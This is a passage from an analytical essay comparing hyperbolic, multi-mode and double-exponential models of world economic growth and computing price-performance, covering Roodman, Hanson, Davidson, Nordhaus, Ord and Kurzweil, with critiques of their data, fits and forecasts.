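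Hanson also backtested the models by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-term sum forecast a 35-fold rise in output by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in his series. The three-term model, which he preferred, forecast only a 22-fold rise because it put the switch to industry in 2060. It did get the industrial doubling time almost exactly right.

An endless series of such modes would roughly follow a hyperbola. If each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and is over a hundred times faster than the last, their durations shrink like a geometric series and add up to a finite time. In Hanson's three-term model, output doubled about 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, then 7.6 times under farming before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. On average, this corresponds to a B of about 0.9. The two readings differ mainly in the periods between these jumps,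 when a series of exponentials allows the growth rate to stay constant for a long time with no sign of when the next jump will come.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

An ordinary curve fit treats history as a fixed curve plus a separate error for each date. If a plague pushes output far below the curve in one century, the formula still puts the next century back on it. Real economies have to carry on from wherever the plague left them. Roodman built this into the growth equation by adding a random term:

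dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The first part is the growth equation with an extra term, δ·Y, for steady decay such as lost knowledge or worn-out tools. In the second part, dW is a tiny random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the size of the steps.

In this model, a shock changes the size of the economy, and size determines later growth. With B = 0.55, a catastrophe that halves output also cuts the growth rate by about a third. If we ignore decay and further shocks, the wait for the singularity becomes 46% longer, so a singularity 1,000 years away would instead be 1,460 years away. A lucky early invention has the opposite effect. Roodman simulated twenty histories that all start from the real output of 10,000 BC. In one, output reaches infinity by 3000 BC, while in others it has not done so by AD 5000.

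To fit the equation, Roodman calculated the probability distribution that each observation implies for the next one, then chose the four constants that make the whole recorded sequence most probable. This method can handle uneven gaps between observations, which shrink from 5,000 years at the start of the series to nine at the end. When he tried it on artificial histories generated from his own equation, its estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a regression like Kremer's. That test shows only how well the method works if the equation is right. He chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the mathematics solvable, and he acknowledges that it may misrepresent how random history is.

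### B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a simpler method and DeLong's figures without the adjustment for quality, and implies a similar B, between 0.5 and 0.75.

Half of the simulated histories of gross world product that start in 10,000 BC reach infinity by 1527. Half of those that start in 2019, at $73.6 trillion, do so by 2047. The 95% range of ±16 years around 2047 reflects uncertainty in estimating the median from the data, and individual histories also vary around that median. The estimated chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. This estimate accounts for random variation within the equation but assumes the equation is correct, and the chance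 that it is wrong is far greater than 1 in 10^69.

The date moves around with the data:

| Data used | B | Median singularity date |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one value per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Same, with uncertain early values lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Same, with uncertain early values raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From 1 million BC, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
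| From 1 million BC, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| From 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Same, with DeLong's figures | 0.52 | 2022 |

Errors in estimates of ancient output have surprisingly little effect on the projected date of the singularity, at least if they all go in the same direction. Recent data matter more. Extending the end of the series from 2000 to 2019 made the median date 16 years later, so the projected singularity receded almost as fast as time passed, much as it did for Johansen and Sornette.

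Using every year after 1950 also lowers B, to 0.43 for the series that starts in 10,000 BC. Roodman prefers one value per decade because yearly figures include booms and slumps that soon cancel out, and these make growth look less responsive to size than it is. This is a fair reason, but using one value per decade also leaves fewer data points from the decades in which growth failed to accelerate.

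The equation does worse on other records. For population alone, the median date is 2175. For income per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity before 6600 BC, so the fit cannot describe what happened. Even for GWP, when the series starts at 1 million BC, the fit to yearly data gives humanity only a 2% chance of ever taking off from its starting point, while the fit from 10,000 BC makes take-off almost certain.

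### The Industrial Revolution and the slowdown as surprises

Roodman backtested the equation by refitting it to the data before a given date and checking where the next observation fell among thousands of simulated continuations. When the equation is fitted to data up to 1700, the output of 1820, $741 billion, is at the 95th percentile. An observation should be that high one time in twenty, but the next two, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile, even though each refit included the fast growth before it. Three in a row above the 90th percentile would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. The last four observations, from 1990 onwards, were at low percentiles.

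When Roodman fitted the whole record, the percentiles fell with every observation from 1960 on. His model lets shocks to the size of the economy persist, but it can't represent the fact that shocks to the growth rate persist too. Its errors therefore remain correlated, even though it was designed to deal with correlated errors. In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter argued that acceleration and stagnation each tend to continue, and guessed that allowing for this would delay Roodman's dates by at least 20 to 40 years.

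A switch between two exponentials would also produce a burst of surprisingly fast growth followed by decades of steady growth. On this point the record favours Hanson's reading, though not decisively. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and that the latest may be a pause of a century or so.

AI Impacts ran a cruder backtest, extrapolating from various points in history to the date when growth would reach infinity (the singularity). Growth between about AD 1 and 500 implied a date between 1700 and 2000, and growth between 500 and 1000 implied about 2100. Extrapolations made at any time between 1300 and 1950 would have agreed impressively well, placing the singularity in the later twentieth century, which has now passed without one.

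### World growth up to 2026

The two models can also be compared with the IMF's projection for 2026. The growth rates below are calculated from the doubling times, dates and exponents already given, with a plain hyperbola in place of Roodman's median path.

| Source | World growth in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55 and singularity in 2047 | 9.0% |
| Hanson, three modes | 5.9% |
| Hanson, sum of four exponentials | 4.7% |
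| IMF projection | 3.0% |

All three curves are too high. Hanson's should be lowered by about 0.7 percentage points because his data include DeLong's adjustment for quality. After that correction, the four-term sum is only about a point above the IMF's figure. The hyperbola implies that output should have grown by 69% between 2019 and 2026, but growth of about 3% a year, roughly the actual average across the pandemic slump and the recovery, adds up to 23%.

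Slow growth today is evidence against a hyperbola with a singularity in 2047, but much weaker evidence against Hanson's next mode. In his illustration of a new mode that becomes noticeable in 2041, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the preceding two million years. Because the theory allows so little warning, it is hard to test before the event, and the growth figures of 2026 can't support it either.

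### Davidson on what the extrapolation can show

Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, studied the model while preparing a report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30% a year. He at first thought Roodman's extrapolation deserved more weight than the usual forecasts of 3% or less, but he changed his mind.

One of Davidson's reasons is that growth in Roodman's equation depends only on the size of the economy. World output in 2020 was far above its twentieth-century average, so the equation implied growth of about 7% that year, while growth in the richest economies was closer to 2%. By starting at 7% instead of 2%, the equation in effect skipped nearly two doublings of the growth rate, and on a hyperbola the early doublings take longest. When Davidson set 2020 growth to 2%, the median date for explosive growth moved from 2043 to about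 2110 or later. With 3.5%, close to the recent world average, it moved to about 2075.

The shift is so large because the time left, 1/(B·g), is inversely proportional to the growth rate g. With B = 0.55, the singularity is 26 years away if growth in 2020 is 7%, 52 years away if it is 3.5% and 91 years away if it is 2%. The same calculation from the IMF's 3.0% growth figure for 2026 gives about 2087. Davidson didn't claim that his adjusted versions were better models, since recent growth may have been unusually slow. But a forecaster has to match either today's output or today's growth rate, and that choice alone moves the date by decades.

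His deeper objection is that Roodman's theory relies on a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who produce more new ideas, and that this loop broke down in the leading economies around 1880 as fertility fell. In other economic models, ideas get harder to find, so it takes a growing number of researchers just to keep growth constant. These models can explain why growth accelerated before 1900 and was steady afterwards, and they predict that it will slow as population levels off.

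Davidson thinks advanced AI could restore the feedback loop, with AI systems taking the place of extra people. The hyperbola is therefore somewhat useful for showing how powerful such a feedback has been in the past. However, it assumes that the feedback is already operating, so it can't predict when advanced AI will arrive and transform the economy, though some people have tried to use it that way.

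### Nordhaus's tests

If AI were about to accelerate growth, signs of it might appear in economic statistics first. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out what those signs would be and looked for them in US data.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software, which improves at a constant rate h. What matters is how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if businesses respond to cheaper computers by spending a larger share of their money on them. In that case capital's share of income tends towards 100%, and output comes to depend almost entirely on capital that output itself produces. The growth rate then approaches

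h + s·(Y/K)·e^(ht)

where s is the share of output invested and Y/K is the ratio of output to capital at the start. Nordhaus calls this a singularity and sets the threshold at growth of 20% a year. In the terms used here it is double-exponential growth, with no singularity date, though it is quite fast enough. With an elasticity of 1.25 and h at 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years, and by year 80 wages are rising 200% a year even though workers receive a vanishing share of income.

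| Sign of an approaching take-off | US evidence | Distance at current trend |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | |
| Accelerating productivity | No, growth peaked in the 1950s | |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | About 100 years |
| Accelerating capital relative to output | No | |
| Rising share of information capital | Yes | More than 100 years |
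| Hidden gains in industries outside IT | No | |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". According to the forum discussion, the version that Nordhaus (2021) published in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* also examined wages, whose growth was slowing when it should have been speeding up if the singularity were near.

The tests are good evidence that computers had not begun to transform growth by the mid-2010s. They are weaker as forecasts, because the 100-year figures assume that capital will go on replacing labour about as easily as it did then. Nordhaus says there is no reason for this elasticity of substitution to stay constant. A machine that could do most of a researcher's job would change it, and earlier trends in the capital share could not show how soon such a machine would arrive. The tests seem more useful for monitoring whether growth is being transformed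 than for predicting when it will be.

### AI labour in the growth equation

The case for renewed acceleration can be written down in two lines. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Ord starts from Charles Jones's rule for research, which Kremer also considered:

dA/dt = k·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here k is a constant, L is the number of researchers, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The power λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling.

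Now suppose AI systems do the research. Their labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency with which they use it, so L = C·A, and substituting this gives

dA/dt = k·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation with B = λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, B is 0.3 and growth is hyperbolic even with no new computers. If β is 1 instead, B is −0.2 and growth slows. As in Kremer's theory, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Ord adds that A measures efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out gains from more intelligent AI.

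A second loop runs through the wider economy. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, Coefficient Giving's summary of Davidson's report, explains that if machines can replace workers, output can buy more machines, which produce more output. Roodman gives an example in which labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1 and produce output of 1. Each generation adds its output to the stock of every input, so the inputs double to 2 and then triple to 6. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises from 1 to 4. Tripling all the inputs then multiplies output by nine, to 36.

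Critics object that such results are sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out that in a simple model where output depends only on capital, growth eventually fades if returns are slightly below constant and becomes hyperbolic if they are slightly above. Roodman makes a similar objection to the usual forecasts. In models where every input responds to output, constant growth also requires exact parameter values, and economists get it only by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate. He also finds that his example economy stays unstable unless ideas get harder to find about three times as steeply as US research data suggest. That instability can also lead to collapse. When he added natural resources that production uses up, his simulated economy collapsed instead of exploding.

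### Tasks that machines do slowly

AI might do most tasks very cheaply and still leave some that need people, physical experiments or time. If those tasks are essential, they hold back everything else. In Nordhaus's model, this case corresponds to an elasticity of substitution below 1, where capital's share of income shrinks and economic growth falls back towards the growth rate of the slow input.

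A simple formula with an elasticity of one half shows the size of the effect. Let automated tasks make up a fraction m of the economy, let their productivity rise to X times its present level, and let the other tasks stay as they are. Output relative to today is then

1 / (m/X + 1 − m)

If half of all tasks are automated and X is 10, output rises only 1.8-fold. Even with an infinite X, output only doubles. The limit is tenfold with 90% of tasks automated and a hundredfold with 99%.

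This is a strong argument against infinite output and a moderate one against rapid growth. It works well while people still do a large share of tasks, but a hundredfold rise in output would still be far larger than the rise during the Industrial Revolution, and if AI could do every task, this limit would disappear. In Nordhaus's example, labour productivity doubles when an aeroplane needs one pilot instead of two, but rises without limit when it needs none. So far, slow sectors have reduced growth only a little. Nordhaus estimates that shifts in what Americans buy have lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

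The formula applies to research as well as to the whole economy. If software improves quickly but each new chip still needs years of factory work, B can be positive for a while and then fall as the factory work starts to dominate. An estimate of λ and β from the early years would not reveal the later fall.

### The time round the loop

Ord raises a different objection, which applies even if B is positive and every task is automated. The growth equation assumes instant feedback, which is wrong for AI because a system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

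Let Aₙ be the level of AI after n trips round the loop, and Tₙ the time taken by the nth trip. Then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

and the date after n trips is T₁ + T₂ + ... + Tₙ. If every trip takes a year, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. There can be no singularity, however large the gains. With f(A) = A², the continuous equation gives a hyperbola, but the step-by-step version gives only double-exponential growth.

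Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. Generation times that halve on every trip have a finite total, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. This is also why a hyperbola's doublings fit into a finite time and a double exponential's don't. If the total is finite, even adding 1 to A on every trip is enough to produce a singularity.

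An old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks it very unlikely that any real loop could keep speeding up like this. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fast loops probably run out of improvements unless the slow ones also make progress.

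By the same reasoning, the historical hyperbola could never have reached infinity, even if fertility had stayed high. Greater output supports more people, whose ideas raise output further, but people take decades to grow up and have ideas, which limits how fast this loop can run.

Even with a minimum generation time, growth could be extreme. If Solomonoff's doublings could never take less than a month, speeds would rise 32-fold in a little under four years and then about 4,000-fold every year after that, until they reached some other limit. When each trip round the loop multiplies A by a constant factor, Ord expects growth to accelerate while the generation time falls, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally level off. For a time this would look like a hyperbola, but the fast exponential that followed would be a new mode in Hanson's sense. Its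 doubling time would depend on how quickly AI developers can get round the loop. They can measure that directly, but they can't infer it from the speed-ups of 5000 BC and 1800.

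## Kurzweil's curve of computing power per dollar

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thought a century of price data showed the effect of this feedback loop. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought with each of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the tabulating machines of the 1890 US census. The points curved upwards on a log scale.

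### The formula and its forecasts

By Kurzweil's account, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The essay also gives a formula for the whole century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, and x is the time since 1900 in centuries, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^x − 11

Kurzweil's curve is a double exponential: the growth rate itself grows, by 1.2% a year. On this curve, $1,000 buys one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. It doesn't reach one year until 2015, so the yearly doubling that Kurzweil reported for 2001 was faster than his own curve implies. He extended the curve and concluded that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain around 2023, and that of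 all human brains around 2049.

The curve's unit of computation changes in 2000, where the historical record ends and the forecast begins. From then on, the figures assume the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which Kurzweil took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that the switch was worth about six years of progress.

### Where the second exponential comes from

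Kurzweil's theory starts with knowledge of how to build computers, W, and assumes that price-performance V is proportional to it. If better computers also add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt is proportional to W, and both grow exponentially. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, which he assumes grows exponentially too:

dW/dt = k·N·W, with N = e^(ct)

The growth rate of W is now k·e^(ct), and integrating it gives

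ln W = constant + (k/c)·e^(ct)

The second exponential is therefore the assumed growth in spending. The 2001 essay contains an algebra error that leads to an expression of the form (C^(at))^(bt), which equals C^(abt²) and has a logarithm that is only quadratic. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, corrects the error.

If the growth rate of price-performance is proportional to spending, as the theory assumes, then the fitted 1.2% annual rise in that growth rate implies that spending on computing also rose by only 1.2% a year throughout the twentieth century. But *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s. Even if spending rose only a tenth as much as the number of machines, price-performance should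 have grown more than ten times as fast in the 1910s as in the 1890s. No data show an increase close to that. The derivation explains how a double exponential could arise, but it doesn't account for the one that Kurzweil fitted.

The appendix also derives a double exponential from a second model, in which each user of a network gains a little from every other user and knowledge grows as W + W·ln W. It considers power laws that would give a singularity date, but sets them aside partly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. The same objection applies to the later values of the double exponential.

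### Three constants and three points

A double exponential has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through any three rising points that bend upwards on a log scale. A hyperbola also has three and can usually do the same. The fit is evidence about the shape of growth only to the extent that the remaining machines lie closer to the double exponential than to alternative curves, and Kurzweil gives the formula without making that comparison.

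The forecast depends heavily on the middle point. The table keeps the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 and changes only the one for 1950 (all figures are calculations per second per $1,000):

| Curve | 1950 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's double exponential | 1.2 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Flatter double exponential | 10 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Exponential | 160 | 5.2 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ |

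Raising the 1950 value about ninefold lowers the forecast for 2023 by a factor of 50 and for 2049 by a factor of nearly 190,000. An error that large in the 1950 value is plausible, because machines of the same date often differ by more than ninefold.

Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) points out that, even by Kurzweil's own data, the best machine of 2023 fell two orders of magnitude short of 10¹⁶. The flatter curve would have given a much closer prediction. The allowance for cheap neural-network calculations can't explain the shortfall, because the last machine on Kurzweil's updated list, Google's TPU v5e, is itself a chip for neural networks.

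Kurzweil's three doubling times also fit a hyperbola about as well as a double exponential. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. If it was three years in 1930 and one year in 2000, it was 2.2 years in 1958, the middle of Kurzweil's second period, and reaches zero in 2035. A double exponential with the same doubling times in 1930 and 2000 gives 1.9 years for 1958. Both are close to Kurzweil's rounded figure of two years.

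### The machines before 1940

Much of the bend in the curve comes from the early machines, which people know least about. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), could not find the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's plot or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation. They built their own series from a dataset that came largely from the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* compared machines going back to hand calculation. Kurzweil has shown Moravec's machines on a separate chart as evidence of the same progression.

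Moravec needed a measure that could cover both a clerk and a supercomputer. He divided the information handled in one operation by the average time an operation takes:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8)

The formula's denominator assumes seven additions for every multiplication. A clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80 takes an average of 16 seconds per operation. Nordhaus also used the formula. Many early machines couldn't multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition.

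The three series differ widely for the four decades from 1900 to 1940. Kurzweil's formula gives an improvement in price-performance of about 6,000-fold. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) uses Muehlhauser and Rieber's graph to estimate an improvement of 2.4 orders of magnitude in 48 years, a rate equivalent to 100-fold over four decades. Nordhaus finds that costs fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, or by a factor of 1.3 over four decades, but the standard error of 1.0% a year means they may not have fallen at all.

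Nordhaus's own estimate of pre-war progress changed. AI Impacts describes the progress in his 2001 draft as negative, while Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, suggests a gain of perhaps tenfold in the century before the war. He collected data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates of a single machine's performance differed by as much as a factor of three.

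Part of the gap between Kurzweil and Nordhaus is probably due to what they count as the price. Nordhaus includes operating costs, and an adding machine needs a paid operator. The operator's skill also matters. At a contest in Tokyo in 1946, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. Results like this make it hard to believe that there had been several thousandfold progress over the preceding decades, at least for the ordinary office work that most of these machines did.

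A single change in growth rate around 1940 could look like steady acceleration. If computing power per dollar had grown at exactly Muehlhauser and Rieber's average rates, tenfold every 20 years until 1940 and tenfold every 5.2 years since, its doubling time would have been six years before 1940 and 1.6 years afterward. A double exponential fitted through the resulting values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 has a doubling time of 6.2 years in 1900, 2.5 in 1950 and 1.0 in 2000, which suggests smooth acceleration even though the growth rate changed only once. The fitted curve stays within a factor of about 11 of the assumed values between 1900 and 2000, but is 600,000 times too high by 2030.

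The data scatter so much that the fit can be off by a factor of 11 without it being obvious. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to simulate a brain, estimate that the price-performance of supercomputers at any one time spans at least an order of magnitude. Early values far from the rest of the data also strongly affect the fit.

### After the war

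Nordhaus dates the break to 1944, though his data can't distinguish that year from the years around it. He also estimated a separate rate of improvement for each decade after the war. The table converts his rates into doubling times and compares them with those Kurzweil's formula gives for the middle of each period.

| Period | Doubling time, Nordhaus (years) | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula (years) |
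|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

On a double exponential, the doubling time should shrink in every row. In Nordhaus's data it lengthens for thirty years, drops sharply in the mid-1980s and then lengthens slightly. Only the changes in 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, and both are accelerations. This gives Kurzweil some support, since progress was faster after 1985 than before. But two jumps in sixty years look more like a series of exponentials than one smooth double exponential.

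Other datasets give different long-run rates, even for the decades when records are good:

| Dataset | Years per tenfold gain since about 1940 | Years per tenfold gain, later period |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 draft | 5 | 4 (1980s and 1990s) |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 5.2 | 4 (2000–2014) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, instructions per second | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, floating-point operations | 7.7 | |
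| Wikipedia price table | 3.9 (since 1961) | 3.2 (1997–2015) |

The first two rows agree partly because both rely on Moravec. Sandberg and Bostrom used a separate collection by John McCallum. They also reanalysed data from Kurzweil's 1999 book and summarised it with a single exponential that rises tenfold every 6.7 years.

The Wikipedia table shows how easy it is to pick a favourable dataset. It lists the cost of a billion floating-point operations per second at different dates, and it shows the fastest long-run progress of any row. But it has only two entries before 1990, and AI Impacts found that its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any current price it could find. Multiplying that price by ten slows the recent rate from a tenfold gain every 3.2 years to one every 3.8 years. The table implies a tenfold gain every 4.3 years before 1997, so this one correction removes most of the acceleration.

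### Choosing the machine, the price, the benchmark and the number format

The choice of machine can affect the measured growth rate more than changes in the technology do. Sandberg and Bostrom put the price-performance of ordinary computers in 2007 at about 10⁹ instructions per second per $1,000. They also mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already delivered a billion floating-point operations per second for 20 cents, or 5 × 10¹² per $1,000. A typical graphics card of 2023 delivered about 8 × 10¹³. The doubling time over those years is a little under one year if the starting point is the ordinary computer, and 3.8 years if it is the graphics chip.

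Both calculations use real machines, but the first also includes the jump from the analyst's switch between kinds of processor, and it mixes instructions with floating-point operations. A plot of the best machine at each date tends to jump whenever a new kind of processor becomes good enough to include, even if that kind had been improving steadily for years.

Sandberg and Bostrom found that progress was slowest in the 1970s and 1980s, and suggested that cheap home computers with weak processors may have caused this. If so, the slowdown reflects what people bought as much as what engineers could build, and a plot of only the best machines might not show it.

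But such a plot is also biased, because an analyst now has far more machines to choose from. Suppose price-performance scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The best of ten machines will then typically be 0.8 orders of magnitude above the trend, and the best of a thousand will be 1.6 above it. Going from ten candidates to a thousand therefore raises the best price-performance by a factor of seven, even without any technical progress.

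steve.blog's *the moores law update for 128 years* (2024), by the investor Steve Jurvetson, shows such a plot, and describes "thousands of invisible dots below the line". It covers an improvement of 10²¹, an average doubling time of 1.8 years, and Jurvetson treats it as a straight line. The last dot, for 2026, is a prediction about a chip that its maker had yet to produce in the newer form. So people have drawn both an exponential and a double exponential through much the same history.

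Computing power per dollar depends on whether the price covers the whole computer or only the processor. In Nordhaus's example from late 2005, a Dell computer cost $809 and its processor $218. At those prices, a record that switches from whole computers to bare chips shows a 3.7-fold jump in computing power per dollar. Spread over forty years, the jump adds a minor amount to annual growth, about three percentage points, but in a record of the last ten years it would be a large part of the trend. Plots that start with complete mainframes and end with graphics cards include a jump of this kind.

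Benchmarks also give different results for the same machines. Nordhaus compared 30 personal computers released within eleven months. Their performance per dollar improved at 38% a year on one test and 24% on another, and the makers of the tests couldn't explain the difference. His index gained about 10 percentage points a year more than one of these tests from 1992 to 2002, enough for a 2.7-fold difference over the decade. Over the full record, though, his index held up well. A direct test of addition and multiplication on a modern Dell gave 470 billion times the power of hand calculation, compared with 410 billion in the index. Linking benchmarks together probably hasn't distorted the total gain much, but it could easily distort the curve over a decade or two.

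The number format has become the most important choice. A chip can do more operations per second if each number uses fewer bits, and the research group Epoch AI notes that this strongly affects measured performance. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,600 graphics card from 2022, performs about 83 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers and 661 trillion on 8-bit ones. Nvidia's highest figure, 1,321 trillion, also assumes that half the numbers are zeros the chip can skip. The card's plotted computing power per dollar can therefore vary by a factor of up to 16, depending on which figure is used.

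If a record changes from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers partway through, growth will seem to speed up. A record that keeps to 32 bits understates growth, because chip designers now devote much of their effort to shorter numbers, which work well for neural networks. It makes sense to use a fixed format to judge whether a trend has continued, and to report the gain from shorter numbers separately.

### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the meaning of "exponential"

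The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), argued that people had stretched Moore's law far beyond what Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore had claimed. Moore was writing about the number of components on a chip, but others turned this into a law about processor speed, the economics of computing and even social development. Sources also disagree about the doubling time. Nordhaus writes that Moore forecast a doubling every 18 months, while steve.blog says Moore never said this and gives his figures as one year in 1965 and two years in 1975.

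Kurzweil replied that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used could never have existed. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The other, bought recently for $2,000, ran a billion per second. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

As Muehlhauser and Rieber point out, Tuomi had said no such thing. He used "exponential" in the strict sense of growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely. Kurzweil's own doubling times fall from three years to one, so they also contradict exponential growth in the strict sense.

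Kurzweil's two computers are good evidence against linear growth, but not evidence for acceleration. If the first cost $4 million and he bought the second around 2003, price-performance rose about eight-millionfold in 36 years. That is a doubling every 1.6 years, the same as the average in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data since 1940. Two points give only an average rate, so they cannot show whether the rate changed.

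### S-curves and their successors

Kurzweil had a better argument for expecting the trend to continue. Any single technology follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off as it approaches its limits. By then a new technology is ready to take over. He counted five: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. A forecast of computing made in 1950 from the correct limits of vacuum tubes would still have been too low, because later computers used transistors.

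A succession of S-curves, one for each technology, explains how a long trend can outlast each technology, but not why the trend should accelerate. If every technology multiplies price-performance by the same factor and lasts equally long, growth is roughly exponential. The trend accelerates only if later S-curves are shorter or steeper.

The history of computing doesn't show the S-curves getting shorter. In Nordhaus's list, electromechanical machines begin in 1902, relays in 1939, vacuum tubes in 1942, transistors in 1956 and microprocessors in 1971. The gaps are 37, 3, 14 and 15 years, and microprocessors have now lasted 55. In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps using carbon nanotubes, to replace flat chips.

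Counting graphics processors and AI chips as new technologies restores the acceleration, and this is defensible because they brought large gains. But integrated circuits contain many other innovations, and someone who chooses which to count after seeing the graph can explain any speed-up as a new S-curve and any slowdown as the end of an old one, so the argument would fit any record.

### The 2023 forecast

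*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applied Kurzweil's curve to the present. Recent studies had found doubling times of two to three years, but the post argued that they covered only graphics processors as their gains levelled off, and that the longer record implied a current doubling time of 0.93 years. On this view, price-performance would rise about 1,000-fold by 2030, compared with about 10-fold under exponential growth.

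The main evidence was Kurzweil's plot with one new point, AMD's RX 7600, which offered 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second for $270. When a commenter asked how the curve could give a 1,000-fold increase in seven years, the author replied that the formula was "simply an eyeballed curve fit to Kurzweil's own curve" and that the number was rough. That figure is hard to reproduce, since a constant doubling time of 0.93 years gives 184-fold in seven years, and a doubling time that shrinks as fast as in Kurzweil's formula gives about 230-fold. The author did say he would expect at least 100-fold.

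The post also claimed that ten-year exponential forecasts made at any time in the last hundred years would have been consistently too low. Nordhaus's figures contradict this. A forecaster who assumed that each period's growth rate would continue into the next would have guessed too low at the breaks of 1945 and 1985, and too high at the other four.

Some commenters doubted that chips could improve so much before running into physical limits. The author replied that price-performance can also rise because chips get cheaper, which is true, but only to a limited extent. One commenter found that AMD had revenue of $23 billion and direct costs of $12 billion in 2023, so selling everything at cost would have improved price-performance by a factor of less than two. Nvidia's margins on AI chips were much higher, reportedly 80 to 90% of the price, and removing them might have produced a one-time improvement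 of five to ten times.

Both forecasts in the table start from the RX 7600 in May 2023. The table also includes a middle forecast in which the doubling time stays at 0.93 years. The figures are in trillions of 32-bit operations per second per $1,000.

| Path | May 2023 | Mid-2025 | November 2026 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold in seven years | 80 | 150 | 250 | 800 |
| Doubling every 0.93 years | 80 | 350 | 1,100 | 15,000 |
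| 1,000-fold in seven years | 80 | 570 | 2,500 | 80,000 |

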